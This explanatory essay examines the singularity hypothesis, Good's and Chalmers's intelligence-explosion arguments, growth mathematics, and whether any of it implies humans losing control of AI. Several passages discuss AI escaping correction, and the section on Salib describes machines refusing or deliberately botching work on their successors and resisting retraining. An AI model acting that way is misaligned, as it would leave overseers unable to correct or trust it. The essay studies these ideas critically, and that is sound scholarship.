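# The Singularity Hypothesis as a Basis for Predicting Loss of Human Control over Intelligent Machines

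## What the singularity hypothesis says and where it came from

The singularity hypothesis is the claim that some quantity, usually the intelligence of machines, will grow at an accelerating rate until it causes a fundamental break in human history. In the best-known version, machines design better machines, which design better ones still, until they are far more intelligent than the people who started the process. Many predictions that humans will lose control of artificial intelligence (AI) rest on this idea. The hypothesis is older than the electronic computer, and its proponents have meant different things by it.

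For *Singularity Hypotheses* (2012), a volume of essays for and against the idea, Eden, Moor and colleagues asked economists, computer scientists, biologists and philosophers what the hypothesis claimed. Accounts differed on the cause, the timescale and whether the singularity was an event or a period. The editors found that all of them described an acceleration that leads to a discontinuity, a point after which history does not go on as before. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) restates this in three parts: a quantity, accelerating growth in that quantity, and a break in human history that the growth brings about. Thorstad, a philosopher, thinks the hypothesis is false, but its defenders could accept this restatement.

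Writers have differed on which quantity is supposed to grow. Ray Kurzweil, the American inventor and writer who did most to popularise the idea, counts how many computations per second a dollar buys. The economist Robin Hanson looks at rates of economic growth, and the futurists Alvin and Heidi Toffler looked at the total output of goods and services. These measures need not rise together with machine ability. A dollar could buy more and more computation while no machine got any better at designing machines. Thorstad uses the general intelligence of artificial agents, which is supposed to rise through recursive self-improvement, the feedback loop in which an AI system improves AI systems, including its own ability to make further improvements. Some critics doubt that general intelligence is a single measurable thing. Thorstad grants that it is, for the sake of argument, and disputes the claim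 about its growth.

The growth also has to continue well past human intelligence, so growth that stalled slightly above it would not qualify. Most defenders have in mind a machine several orders of magnitude (factors of ten) more intelligent than the average person. The philosopher David Chalmers considers a machine at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse.

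Thorstad describes the break in two ways. In one place it is a discontinuity after which human fate depends largely on how people interact with artificial agents. In another, artificial agents are by then firmly in control of human destiny. Under the first description, the growth could run its full course and still leave open whether humans keep control. Under the second, loss of control is part of what "singularity" means, so using the hypothesis as evidence for loss of control would be circular.

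### Three things called the singularity

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of AI and founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, complained in a 2007 essay for the institute that people kept mixing together three different ideas under the name "singularity."

The broadest version of the hypothesis is accelerating change, Kurzweil's theme. Technology supplies the tools for making better technology, so progress speeds up, and a forecaster who expects the next few decades to resemble the last few will underestimate how much changes. In its strong form, the idea is that progress follows curves smooth enough to predict when inventions will arrive.

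An intelligence explosion is a more specific process, in which machines design better machines and machine intelligence therefore rises faster and faster. The British statistician I. J. Good gave the classic argument for it in the 1960s.

Yudkowsky credits the event horizon idea to Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer. Vinge thought that people cannot foresee what minds greater than their own will do, so they cannot forecast past the moment such minds appear. The name comes from the boundary around a black hole past which an outside observer can see nothing.

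Accelerating change, an intelligence explosion and unpredictability can each occur without the other two, as three versions of a chip-making firm show. In the first, human engineers double the speed of the firm's chips every two years for a century, and every other industry speeds up by using them. This is accelerating change, but there is no intelligence explosion because no machine designs anything, and the firm can predict its chip speeds a decade ahead. In the second, the firm builds a program that writes better chip-design programs, each in half the time of the one before, while drug trials, farming and house building continue at their old pace. This is an intelligence explosion inside one firm without general acceleration outside it, and customers can still predict what they will get as long as the programs only design chips. In the third, the engineers need a hundred years of slow,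 even work to build one program much cleverer than any person, and the program finds no way to improve itself. Nothing has accelerated or exploded, but nobody at the firm can predict what the program will propose.

Yudkowsky's essay adds that the three ideas support one another in their mild forms but contradict one another in their strong forms. For example, a forecaster who extends today's chip trend to 2099, past the arrival of machines smarter than people, assumes that those machines will not speed up the trend and that the world after their arrival can be predicted.

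The term "singularity" still has no settled meaning. AISafety.info, a group that writes introductions to AI safety, says that the term is used inconsistently and that researchers on AI alignment (the work of making AI systems pursue the aims people intend) no longer use it much. Executives still do. In July 2026 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said that the world was now in the singularity, but also that the transition was part of one exponential curve with no decisive tipping point. This is a claim about accelerating change and does not imply an intelligence explosion.

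### From Butler's letter to Kurzweil's law

In June 1863 The Press, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, printed a letter from the English writer Samuel Butler under the title *Darwin Among the Machines*. Butler treated machines as a new kingdom of life, shaped by their usefulness to people as animals are shaped by natural selection. He argued that people were creating their own successors by giving machines more power to regulate themselves every day, and that this power would one day be to machines what intellect had been to humans. He expected machines to rule kindly, since they would need humans to feed them, repair them and help them reproduce, and he compared the human future to the life of a horse or a dog. He then called for every machine on earth to be destroyed, and said that any objection that this was impossible would prove that human servitude had already begun.

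It is hard to tell how seriously Butler meant this. He thought the change would take ages, and the humans in his letter lose their place by depending on machines a little more each day, not through runaway growth.

The American writer Henry Adams added the idea of acceleration. In 1904 he proposed measuring technological progress by the coal a society burns, and in 1909 he drew history as a curve climbing towards a vertical line. Eden and colleagues think this was probably the first such drawing.

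The word "singularity" came later. In *John von Neumann*, a memorial article about the mathematician, Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation with him about the ever faster progress of technology. That progress seemed to be heading for "some essential singularity" in human history, after which life could not go on in its familiar form. Later writers usually attribute these words to von Neumann. But Ulam put quotation marks around another remark of von Neumann's just before and not around these words, so "singularity" may well be Ulam's own term. The conversation, as Ulam reports it, was about technology in general and did not mention intelligent machines.

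Alan Turing said in 1951 that thinking machines would before long outstrip human powers and that people should expect them to take control (Muehlhauser, 2012, *AI Risk & Opportunity*). In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), Good, who had broken German codes with Turing during the war, described how machines could come to surpass people. He never used the word "singularity", and at that time he was anxious but optimistic. He opened by saying that the survival of man depended on the early construction of such a machine. He also added a condition that people often omit when they quote him, which was that the machine be docile enough to explain how to keep it under control.

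Vinge connected the word "singularity" with intelligent machines. The earliest example in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* entry is a short piece he wrote for the January 1983 issue of the magazine Omni. In it he compared the coming of greater-than-human intelligence to the knotted space-time at the centre of a black hole. He was partly complaining as a novelist that, to set an intelligible story more than a century ahead, an author needed a nuclear war in between to hold progress back. In a 2001 interview, he said that he and von Neumann both expected a future that nobody could know, but that for him the underlying reason was that technology would create something smarter than humans.

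Ten years after the Omni piece came the paper that most later writers cite, Vinge's *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), which he wrote for a NASA symposium. It listed four routes to superhuman intelligence:

- computers that "wake up" and surpass human minds;
- large computer networks that do so together with their users;
- links between person and computer so close that the user counts as superhumanly intelligent;
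- biological improvement of the human brain.

Only a computer that wakes up by itself would plainly be separate from the people who might fail to control it. In the other routes, humans are part or all of the superhuman mind. Vinge thought that amplifying human intelligence was probably easier, since evolution had already solved the hardest problems. He had hoped it would also be safer, but he became unsure because amplified individuals might form "a rather sinister elite". He also thought that a mind engineers built from scratch might be gentler than humans, who evolved over millions of years to treat competition as deadly.

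Vinge mostly feared the singularity. He called it an "exponential runaway beyond any hope of control" and named human extinction as one possible result. He saw no way to prevent the singularity, because if one country held back, another would get there first. He also described the best outcome he could hope for, in which humans become their own successors and live as long as they like.

Others were more enthusiastic. The roboticist Hans Moravec revived the study of technological acceleration with *Mind Children* (1988), whose title suggests that he regarded intelligent machines as humanity's offspring. Kurzweil's essay on the law of accelerating returns then described evolution, including technological evolution, as a process with positive feedback, in which the more capable methods produced by one stage are used to create the next, so the rate of progress itself rises exponentially. In Edge's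 *The Singularity*, Kurzweil claimed that the rate of progress doubles every decade, and that the twenty-first century will therefore bring 20,000 years of progress at the rate of its beginning. If the first decade brings twenty years' worth of progress, the second forty, and so on, the ten decades do add up to about that figure (20,460). But the result depends on the assumptions that the rate doubles every decade and that progress can be measured in years' worth at all.

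Eden and colleagues reconstruct the argument that advocates base on such curves. The argument is that technological progress has long been accelerating, and that there are good reasons to expect the acceleration to continue for several more decades. If it does, it will transform human bodies, minds, societies and economies, so this transformation is likely. The argument does not require machines that improve themselves, and it includes no claim about control. Kurzweil looked forward to the transformation, expecting people to overcome ageing, disease and death.

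The same expectation has led to both hope and fear, in Good's case in the same person. In *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, an extract from a book on AI risk, Barrat quotes a biographical note that Good wrote in 1998, aged eighty-two. Good now suspected that "survival" in his famous first sentence should be replaced by "extinction". He thought international competition would make it impossible to stop the machines from taking over, and he compared people to lemmings. In the note as Barrat quotes it, Good does not retract his prediction of an intelligence explosion, but his view of how people and governments would behave around it had changed. This suggests that the growth claim alone did not determine whether he was hopeful or afraid.

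### What it means to lose control

Loss of control is a state in which humans can no longer correct, stop or redirect AI systems that shape important outcomes. It comes in degrees. In the mildest cases, a single system escapes its operators. For example, a company might be unable to shut down a program because copies are running on computers the company does not own, though the owners of those computers still could. It is worse if people could switch the system off only by causing unacceptable harm, because hospitals and power stations would stop with it. In more severe cases, humans still make many small decisions, but AI systems together determine how an economy or an army develops, and no government can change the direction. In the most severe cases, the loss is permanent, and no later generation can regain control. Examples include extinction and a lasting version of Butler's future,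 in which humans live as contented domestic animals.

Cases along this scale differ in how much of human life the systems affect and in how hard it would be to recover, and either can increase without the other. Evidence that people sometimes fail to stop one program is therefore weak evidence that humanity will permanently lose control.

Misuse of AI is different from loss of human control. A dictator whose obedient AI runs the secret police still controls it. Everyone else has lost a great deal, but to a person, and the same would be true of Vinge's sinister elite. Willing delegation is also different from loss of control, as long as people can revoke it in practice and not just on paper. Pilots, for example, hand an aircraft to the autopilot and can take it back. Butler's taunt provides a decent test. If people find that they cannot give the machines up, they have lost control, even if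 they agreed to every step.

Losing control is also different from being surprised, since a firm may have no idea what its program will do next and still be able to unplug it. Loss of control would not necessarily be a disaster either, because machines that nobody could correct might still treat people well, as Butler supposed they would.

### The chain from growth to lost control

Someone who wants to get from the singularity hypothesis to the prediction that humans will lose control has to hold four things:

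1. Machines reach human level, at least in the work of designing and improving AI systems.
2. The growth of machine intelligence then accelerates, because the improved machines do the improving.
3. The acceleration lasts long enough to open a large gap between those machines and humans, including humans who have other machines to help them.
4. Humans cannot correct what follows.

Each of these claims could be false even if the ones before it were true. Machines might match human researchers and then improve at a steady pace. Growth might accelerate for a few years and level off while people could still keep up. People might stay in charge of machines far more intelligent than themselves, if they had built them to accept correction. The singularity hypothesis starts from human-level machines and covers the acceleration and the gap in intelligence between machines and people. The claim that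 humans could not correct such machines needs a separate argument about what the machines would aim at and what people could do to stop them, unless the hypothesis's defenders define the break in history as the moment when machines take charge.

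## The argument for an intelligence explosion, premise by premise

Good's argument for an intelligence explosion takes up three sentences of his 1965 paper, and most later versions are attempts to repair it. He defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human, however clever, at every intellectual activity. He then reasons as follows:

1. People will build an ultraintelligent machine.
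2. Designing machines is itself an intellectual activity.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design even better machines.
4. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.
5. The first ultraintelligent machine is therefore the last invention people need ever make, provided it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

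According to organism.earth's page of quotations from the paper, Good thought people would more likely than not build such a machine within the twentieth century.

Scientific American's *Will Artificial Intelligence Surpass Our Own?* quotes the passage with Good's proviso that the machine be docile enough to tell people how to control it. The proviso applies only to his conclusion in the last line, that people could then safely stop inventing. Good expected the explosion to follow whether or not the machine was docile. The proviso is also odd because it relies on the machine to supply the method of control. People would have to trust the machine's advice about how to restrain it, and if they could already trust it that far, they would have solved much of the problem.

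Good wrote that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow, but he gave no argument for this, and it depends on several assumptions. One is that an ultraintelligent machine would design machines better than itself, not just better than anything people could build. Chalmers argues for this assumption in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010), the best-known philosophical restatement of the argument. If people built the machine and it is better at design than they are, it can design something better than the best machine they can build, and therefore better than itself. This works if the machine is better at design than the group that designed it. But Good's definition compares it with any one person, and a modern AI system is the work of many engineers, who use computers and decades of other people's research. A machine could be better at design than each of those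 engineers and still be worse than all of them together. Running many copies of the machine might make up the difference, but the argument would then need a premise about copies.

Good also infers what would happen from what the machine could design, so he assumes that someone has it design new machines or that it starts doing so by itself. He also assumes that the improvements stay large from one machine to the next, because an explosion does not follow if they shrink.

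Good's conclusion may have been more modest than the word "explosion" suggests. The AI researchers Richard Loosemore and Ben Goertzel defend his argument in *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable*, an essay for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET). They point out that Good was more concerned with how the explosion begins than with how far it goes or how fast its later stages proceed. They describe the explosion as beginning with a human-level machine, whereas Good started with a machine already far above every human and so did not have to explain how machines would reach that level.

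### From human level to superintelligence

Chalmers wanted a version precise enough that anyone who rejected the conclusion would have to say which step they rejected. He uses "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average human and "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++", or superintelligence, is as far beyond that human as the human is beyond a mouse. The argument is:

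1. AI will arrive before long.
2. Once AI exists, AI+ will follow soon after.
3. Once AI+ exists, AI++ will follow soon after.
4. AI++ will therefore arrive before too long.

"Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades. These figures are cautious by the standards of the field. Chalmers put the chance of human-level AI before 2100 at somewhat over one half, and in 2010 he said he would be surprised if it arrived within the next thirty years.

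The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci, who heard Chalmers present the argument in a talk, complained in a piece for IEET that Chalmers refused to define any of the three terms. The published paper does define them, but only by comparison with humans and mice, and it assumes for now that a single measure of intelligence covers all three.

Chalmers offers two arguments for expecting human-level AI. One is that the brain is a machine, and people will eventually be able to simulate it closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. The other is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so designers who can plan ahead should be able to produce it much faster. In *The Singularity: A Reply* (2012), his answer to 26 commentaries on the paper, he gave the argument from evolution a secondary role. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom had objected that intelligent observers will always find that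 intelligence evolved on their own planet, even if it almost never evolves. Its evolution on Earth is therefore weak evidence that intelligence is easy to produce.

The step from AI to AI+ depends on extendible methods, which people can easily improve to produce more intelligent systems. Sexual reproduction produces human-level intelligence, but it is not extendible because, as Chalmers remarks, better sex does not produce more intelligent children. Brain simulation may not be extendible either, because past a certain point a more exact simulation of a brain is no more intelligent. Machine learning, the method behind today's leading systems, is a better candidate, since engineers can improve the learning algorithm or extend the training. To reject this step, a critic would have to hold that human intelligence is at or near a limit, either of what is possible or of what people can build. Chalmers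 finds this unlikely, and it would be a strange coincidence if evolution had stopped at or near such a limit.

Chalmers argues for the step from AI+ to AI++ by describing a sequence of machines. Let AI₁ be the first machine above human level, AI₀ its maker, and δ the difference in intelligence between them. Each later machine AIₙ₊₁ is created by AIₙ and exceeds it in intelligence by at least δ. If every machine in the sequence creates another, the sequence eventually reaches superintelligence. Chalmers's reason to expect each machine to have a successor is the proportionality thesis, the claim that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems.

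Chalmers attaches a qualification to every line of the argument, including the conclusion: it holds "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that keeps intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using a capacity they have to create other intelligent systems. Chalmers divides defeaters into two groups:

- Situational defeaters are disasters, such as a nuclear war, and shortages of energy, money or other resources.
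- Motivational defeaters are disinclination, when people or machines do not care to build a successor, and active prevention by legal, financial or military means.

He does not count everything that would stop a singularity as a defeater, because that would make the conclusion nearly trivial. He thinks motivational defeaters are the most likely. But when he asked cadets and staff at West Point whether the United States might try to prevent AI for fear of an intelligence explosion, the consensus was that it would not, because that would make a foreign power more likely to develop it first.

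With this qualification, Chalmers's conclusion describes only what intelligent systems would do if nothing got in the way. A forecast also requires an estimate of how likely such defeaters are, and Chalmers says that considerations internal to artificial intelligence cannot rule them out.

Robin Hanson, one of the commentators, thought the conclusion too weak to matter, because human intelligence is rising anyway and would reach any level given enough time. Chalmers answered that the claim is interesting because of its dates. Average IQ scores have risen by about three points a decade. At that rate people would gain 90 points in 300 years, which might take them to AI+ but nowhere near AI++.

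### Endless improvement with a ceiling

Suppose people score 100 on some scale of intelligence and build a machine that scores 110. In one case, each machine then builds another that is 10% more intelligent than itself. In another, which Chalmers gives as a way his thesis could fail, the percentage gain halves each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5%.

| Generation | Score if every gain is 10% | Score if each gain is half the last |
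|---|---|---|
| 0 (people) | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 110 | 110 |
| 2 | 121 | 115.5 |
| 3 | 133.1 | 118.4 |
| 5 | 161.1 | 120.6 |
| 10 | 259.4 | 121.3 |
| 49 | 10,672 | 121.4 |

With steady gains, the machines pass a hundred times the human score at generation 49. If the gains halve with each generation instead, every machine is still more intelligent than the one that built it, but none ever reaches a score of 122. So a critic can accept that machines will keep designing better machines and still deny that there will be superintelligence.

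The AI researcher Drew McDermott made this objection in his commentary. He held that the argument was unsound because a series of increases, each exponentially smaller than the last, approaches a limit. Chalmers replied that McDermott had overlooked the definitions, which require each machine on the ladder to exceed its maker by at least δ. This reply is logically correct. In the halving case δ is 10 points and the second machine gains only 5.5, so the ladder has just one rung. But although the definitions guarantee that a ladder with enough rungs reaches the top, whether the next rung exists still depends on the proportionality thesis. Chalmers was mildly disappointed that none of the commentators had concentrated on that thesis, since he was inclined to think that the success of his arguments might depend largely on it.

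He needs the thesis to hold for only one type of system, and only for as many steps as it takes to reach superintelligence. If a hundred times human intelligence is enough, that means 49 steps of 10%, or seven doublings.

The choice of scale also matters. Chalmers concedes that almost any measure on which the argument succeeds can be rescaled into one on which it fails. The base-10 logarithms of the scores in the steady case, for example, run 2.00, 2.04, 2.08 and so on, and reach about 4.03 at generation 49. The machines and their order are the same, but on this scale the last is only about twice as intelligent as people, and the percentage gains shrink at every step. "Proportionate" therefore has no definite meaning until someone picks a scale. Chalmers reasonably asks for one that fits intuitive judgements of intelligence. But those judgements come from comparing people with one another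 and with animals, so they give little help in deciding whether a machine is twice or a hundred times as intelligent as a person.

The table also has no dates. If each generation took twice as long to build as the last, progress would be slow even with steady 10% gains. Chalmers gets "soon after" by adding the premise that machines above human level will run on much faster hardware than brains do. Bostrom's later growth model addresses the rate directly by setting design effort against the difficulty of further improvement.

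### Better thinkers and better designers

Chalmers's positive case for the proportionality thesis is short. He expects a 10% increase in intelligence-related capacities to lead to all sorts of breakthroughs, and therefore a gain of well over 10% in the next generation. He cites Alan Turing as evidence. The difference in design capacity between Turing and an average human was relatively small, he says, but it was the difference between designing a computer and designing nothing of importance.

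Thorstad objects that this is one observation from one moment, whereas the thesis has to hold throughout a long process of self-improvement. Nobody denies that slightly better designers have sometimes produced much better machines. The example also favours Chalmers, because Turing worked at the very beginning of computing, before anyone had used up the easy discoveries, and returns that were high then could be low later.

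Thorstad also accuses Chalmers of shifting from intelligence to design capacity. The thesis concerns what happens when intelligence rises, but the example compares people's capacities as designers. Thorstad says many of Turing's contemporaries were more intelligent than he was but much less able to design intelligent systems. If so, the example counts against a close link between intelligence and design capacity. Restating the argument entirely in terms of design capacity does not solve the problem, because it is not obvious that the machines Turing designed had any. It is also not obvious that the gap in design capacity between Turing and an average human was small, since his achievements could equally well show that it was enormous.

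Thorstad is right about the example, but he asks Chalmers to show somewhat more than the argument needs. He writes as if the high returns had to continue indefinitely, when seven doublings might be enough. Still, one historical case cannot show that returns would stay high for even seven doublings, and Chalmers offers no other.

Chalmers's reply includes a parody of Good's argument, suggested by a teacher in the audience at a talk in Berkeley. Suppose that people train a superteacher, who surpasses every existing teacher. Since teachers can train other teachers, the superteacher could train even better ones, and there would "unquestionably" be a teaching explosion. Almost nobody would believe this, although the argument has the same form as Good's. Chalmers thinks it may fail because a teacher who is 10% better need not produce pupils who are 10% better, and because the capacity of the human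 brain limits what any teacher can achieve. A defender of Good's argument can reply that AI designers face no such limit, since they can change the learner as well as the lessons. This is a real difference, but someone has to establish it with facts about AI, because Good's reasoning has the same form in both cases.

John von Neumann considered a closely related problem in the late 1940s. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, recount his idea that machines have a critical size. A machine below that size can build only machines simpler than itself, while one above it can build machines at least as complex as itself, and the process can then become "explosive". Zhang and colleagues suggest that self-improving language models face a similar threshold, which a system crosses when it can form and use a sufficiently complete description of what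 it is improving. They think current models have not crossed it.

Exceeding von Neumann's critical size does not guarantee unlimited gains in intelligence. In the halving case, every machine builds a better one, so the whole series is above that size, but it never reaches 122. A designer also probably doesn't need a full description of itself. Igor Aleksander, another of Chalmers's critics, had said that building a machine of greater than human intelligence would take complete self-knowledge. Chalmers answered that methods such as machine learning and artificial evolution can produce intelligence by a quite different route from the human one. People have trained today's models without anything like a complete account of their own brains, and a machine might train its successor in the same way. Zhang and colleagues consider a narrower process, in which a system rewrites itself without outside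 help.

Good's premise that designing machines is an intellectual activity is true but gives the argument only limited support. Someone who designs AI systems has to judge which of many plausible ideas will work and then test them, which takes time and equipment. A machine could reason much better than its makers and still be only slightly better at picking the right idea, and its tests would need as much time and equipment as theirs.

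### Whether intelligence is one quantity

Good and Chalmers both write as though intelligence were a single thing that a machine could have more or less of. There is some support for this in humans. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and many psychologists explain this pattern by a general factor called *g*. Critics answer that *g* is a statistical artefact, or that there are many ways of assessing a thinker and no single one deserves the name "intelligence". Even if *g* is real in people, the abilities it links might not go together in machines. Daniel Dennett added in his commentary that any measure humans devise will be so human-centred that it distorts what it measures.

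Chalmers's reply to Dennett is that a human-centred measure at least picks out something humans care about, so an explosion in it would matter. His main answer is to rebuild the argument without the word "intelligence". It then needs three things:

- a capacity G that amplifies itself, so that a system with more of G is at least proportionately better at creating systems with G;
- an ability on the part of humans to create systems with more of G than they have themselves;
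- some other capacity H that people care about and that keeps rising, by however little, as G rises far enough.

G might be programming ability, and H some specific kind of reasoning. Suppose that people have a G of 100 and can create a machine with a G of 110. That machine has 1.1 times as much G as people do, so it must be able to create a machine with at least 1.1 times as much G as the best one people can create, or at least 121. The same reasoning applies to each new machine, so G grows past any level and H increases with it, unless a defeater prevents this. G need not be linked to H directly, as long as it is correlated with the capacity to create systems that have H. For example, a system that is brilliant at designing minds might be unhappy itself but still able to design happy ones.

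This answers the objection that intelligence is not one thing, but it does not help with the halving case, because requiring G to amplify itself applies the proportionality thesis to a different capacity.

The rebuilt argument also proves less, because an explosion in programming ability might not extend to other abilities, whereas an explosion in general intelligence can be expected to improve everything that depends on it. Chalmers lists capacities that people care about, including doing science, creating weapons, taking over the world and being happy. He calls it a substantive open question how far such capacities go together, though he suspects that enough of them do to make an explosion interesting. The abilities relevant to loss of control would be those a system needs to escape or resist correction, such as deceiving people, planning against opponents and acquiring resources. An explosion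 in programming ability might bring all of these or only some, and neither Good's reasoning nor Chalmers's establishes which.

### A mind run a million times faster

The AI researcher Marcus Hutter, who thinks a singularity is likely, argued in his 2012 commentary that people should distinguish an intelligence explosion from a speed explosion, in which minds get faster without getting better at thinking. Ray Solomonoff set out the argument for a speed explosion in 1985, and Eliezer Yudkowsky gave a short version in 1996. Suppose that computing speed doubles with every two years of researchers' work, and that the researchers are programs running on the computers. The first doubling takes two years. The researchers now work twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that takes six months, and the infinite series finishes within four years. The laws of physics would stop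 the process at some point, but perhaps only at speeds far beyond human thought.

It is unclear whether a speed explosion would also make minds more intelligent. A mind run a million times faster gets through a year of thought in about 32 seconds, but this would not help it understand a proof that was beyond it at any speed. On the other hand, people often fail at problems only because they run out of time, and in those cases extra speed looks the same as extra intelligence. Chalmers imagines a being that needs only one second for work on the scale of the Manhattan Project, which took hundreds of geniuses five years. He says the gap in intelligence between this being and humans would be at least as wide as the gap between humans and dogs, though perhaps not as wide as the gap between humans and mice.

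Hutter also asked what an explosion would look like from the inside and from the outside. If every mind and everything around it sped up equally, those inside might not notice any change. Chalmers thinks they probably would notice, because some processes in the world would not speed up, giving them a comparison. He agrees with Hutter that speed and intelligence are hard to distinguish. He suggests separating gains in speed from gains in the underlying algorithms, then stipulating which count as gains in "intelligence".

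Such a stipulation has to stay the same throughout an argument. Chalmers says in his 2010 paper that more speed alone does not count as more intelligence. Yet in discussing diminishing returns, he says that a limited gain in intelligence combined with a large gain in speed would have at least some of the effects of an explosion. That combination might have those effects, but it would not be the explosion his argument was meant to establish. If each generation of machines worked twice as fast as the last, the machines in the halving case would get close to their ceiling much sooner but would still never reach 122.

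Speed matters more directly for control. If operators take a day to notice that something is wrong and decide what to do, a program running a million times faster than a human mind has had the equivalent of more than 2,700 years to think. Even if it were no cleverer than the operators, it could have considered every response they were likely to make. Its speed would help less when it had to wait for deliveries or physical experiments, which would take as long as before.

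### Machines that might decline to build successors

Among his motivational defeaters, Chalmers mentions that AI+ systems might be intelligent enough to realise that creating successors is not in their interests. Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, has built a full argument on this possibility. Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, begins with the usual reasons why people fear advanced AI. A highly capable machine could have almost any goal, resources and self-preservation are useful for most goals, and nobody knows how to give a machine exactly the goals they intend. He argues that the same reasons apply when the designer is itself a machine. (He treats words such as "fear" and "want" as shorthand for how such a system would act.)

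Suppose that a machine with the goal of making paper clips builds a more capable machine and copies its own goal into it. Even with the same goal, the new machine would be a stronger competitor for the same steel if the goal gives each machine credit only for the clips it makes itself. The original could avoid creating a competitor by modifying itself instead. In a shorter version of the paper for the Alignment Forum, a website for research on AI alignment, Salib replies that the machine's goals might change in the process. The modified machine would then try to keep its new goals.

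Salib argues that the outcome depends on the order in which machines acquire three abilities: to improve themselves, to recognise the danger in doing so, and to align an improved machine with their own goals. If they can improve themselves before they can see the danger, they may go ahead. If they see the danger first and cannot yet solve alignment, they have reason to wait. Salib thinks waiting is much more likely, because roughly human-level intelligence is enough to understand the danger, while alignment remains hard even for humans. He therefore predicts that progress will level off for a time at about human level, if the decision is left to the machines. Competition might push them on regardless, as it may be pushing human developers now, but he cites findings in game theory which suggest that AI systems could cooperate to resist it more easily than people can. On the Lawfare podcast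 he said only that if machines recognise the risk first, the danger is somewhat lower than in the standard story.

One answer is that some improvements, such as running the same program on faster or additional processors, don't change a machine's goals. A machine might also find more efficient algorithms and prove that they preserve its goals, which would be easier if the goals were simple. Salib's argument is strongest against improvements that involve retraining or a new design, and does much less to rule out a speed explosion.

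The other answer is that developers, rather than the machine, may decide whether it helps build a successor. Developers already use their models to help build the next ones, and a model that does what they ask will help even if the successor threatens the model's own goals. Salib accepts that people might build superintelligent machines without help from AI, and claims only that self-improvement is less likely than most accounts assume.

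If developers wanted to continue, his plateau would happen only if the machines refused to do the work, or deliberately did it badly, and the developers could not overcome this by retraining or replacing them. The intelligence explosion would then not take place, but people would already have lost control of an important decision to machines about as intelligent as humans.

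## What rapid, non-linear growth means

If machines do keep building their successors, whether people could keep up would depend on the pace of improvement. The term "non-linear" leaves that pace almost entirely open. Four kinds of growth come up in arguments about an intelligence explosion. In the equations below, I is the level of intelligence, which starts at 1, and dI/dt is its rate of increase at a given moment.

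| Growth | Rate of change | Level after time t |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | dI/dt = a | 1 + at |
| Exponential | dI/dt = kI | e^(kt) |
| Hyperbolic | dI/dt = kI² | 1/(1 − kt) |
| Logistic | dI/dt = kI(1 − I/K) | K/(1 + (K − 1)e^(−kt)) |

Linear growth adds the same amount every year. Exponential growth adds the same percentage every year, so the doubling time is constant. In hyperbolic growth the percentage rises with the level, so each doubling takes less time than the one before. Logistic growth starts almost exponentially and levels off at a ceiling, K. In the next table, a and k are 0.1 per year and K is 100, so all four curves begin by growing at about 10% a year.

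| Year | Linear | Exponential | Hyperbolic | Logistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 1.10 | 1.11 | 1.11 | 1.10 |
| 2 | 1.20 | 1.22 | 1.25 | 1.22 |
| 5 | 1.50 | 1.65 | 2.00 | 1.64 |
| 9 | 1.90 | 2.46 | 10.0 | 2.42 |
| 10 | 2.00 | 2.72 | infinite | 2.67 |
| 20 | 3.00 | 7.39 | – | 6.95 |
| 50 | 6.00 | 148 | – | 60.0 |
| 100 | 11.0 | 22,026 | – | 99.6 |

After five years the highest of the four values is only a third higher than the lowest. By year 10 the hyperbola has gone to infinity, and by year 100 the exponential curve is more than 200 times as high as the logistic one.

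"Non-linear" means only that a curve is not a straight line, so growth that slows down every year is non-linear too. Even exponential growth can be slow. A blog post from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP) gives the example of a savings account at 1% interest, which grows exponentially but never makes its owner suddenly rich. Thorstad calculates that at 2% a year intelligence would take almost 350 years to rise a thousandfold. If it doubled every two years, it would take twenty years, since ten doublings multiply the level by 1,024. Linear growth can also be very fast, as it would be if a machine gained a thousand times the human level of intelligence every day.

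"Accelerating" is also ambiguous. A rise from 2 to 4 is twice as large as a rise from 1 to 2 in absolute terms, but both are increases of 100%. Exponential growth therefore accelerates only in absolute terms, while hyperbolic growth accelerates in relative terms too. According to Thorstad, Chalmers models the explosion as exponential, but most authors assume faster growth, usually hyperbolic. Evidence that the percentage growth rate was steady would refute hyperbolic growth but not exponential growth, which can still be rapid. A quantity that doubles every month grows about a thousandfold in ten months.

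### Infinity by a fixed date

Solomonoff's speed explosion fits infinitely many doublings into four years because each one (2, 1, ½, ¼ … years) takes half of the time that is left. After n doublings, the level I is 2ⁿ and the time left until year 4 is 4/2ⁿ years, so I = 4/(4 − t), where t is the time in years. This is the hyperbola from the first table with k = ¼. I passes a thousand after ten doublings, about a day and a half before year 4, and a million after twenty, two minutes before year 4.

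Mathematicians say that a curve blows up if it reaches infinity by a finite date. Shrinking doubling times do not guarantee a blow-up. If successive doublings take 2, 1, ⅔, ½, ⅖ years and so on, the doubling time approaches zero, but the total time grows without limit, so the curve has a finite value at every date.

Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari (2025), in *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity*, use an exponent, p, to separate growth that reaches infinity in finite time (a blow-up) from growth that does not. If dI/dt is always at least aIᵖ, with a fixed and p above 1, then I reaches infinity no later than I(0)^(1−p) / (a(p − 1)), where I(0) is the starting level. If dI/dt is instead always at most aIᵖ, with p at 1 or below and a bounded, I never reaches infinity in finite time. In the four-year example, a is ¼, p is 2 and the formula gives 4. A blow-up thus requires each gain in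 intelligence to bring a more than proportional gain in the rate of improvement. Economists express this threshold through the returns to research.

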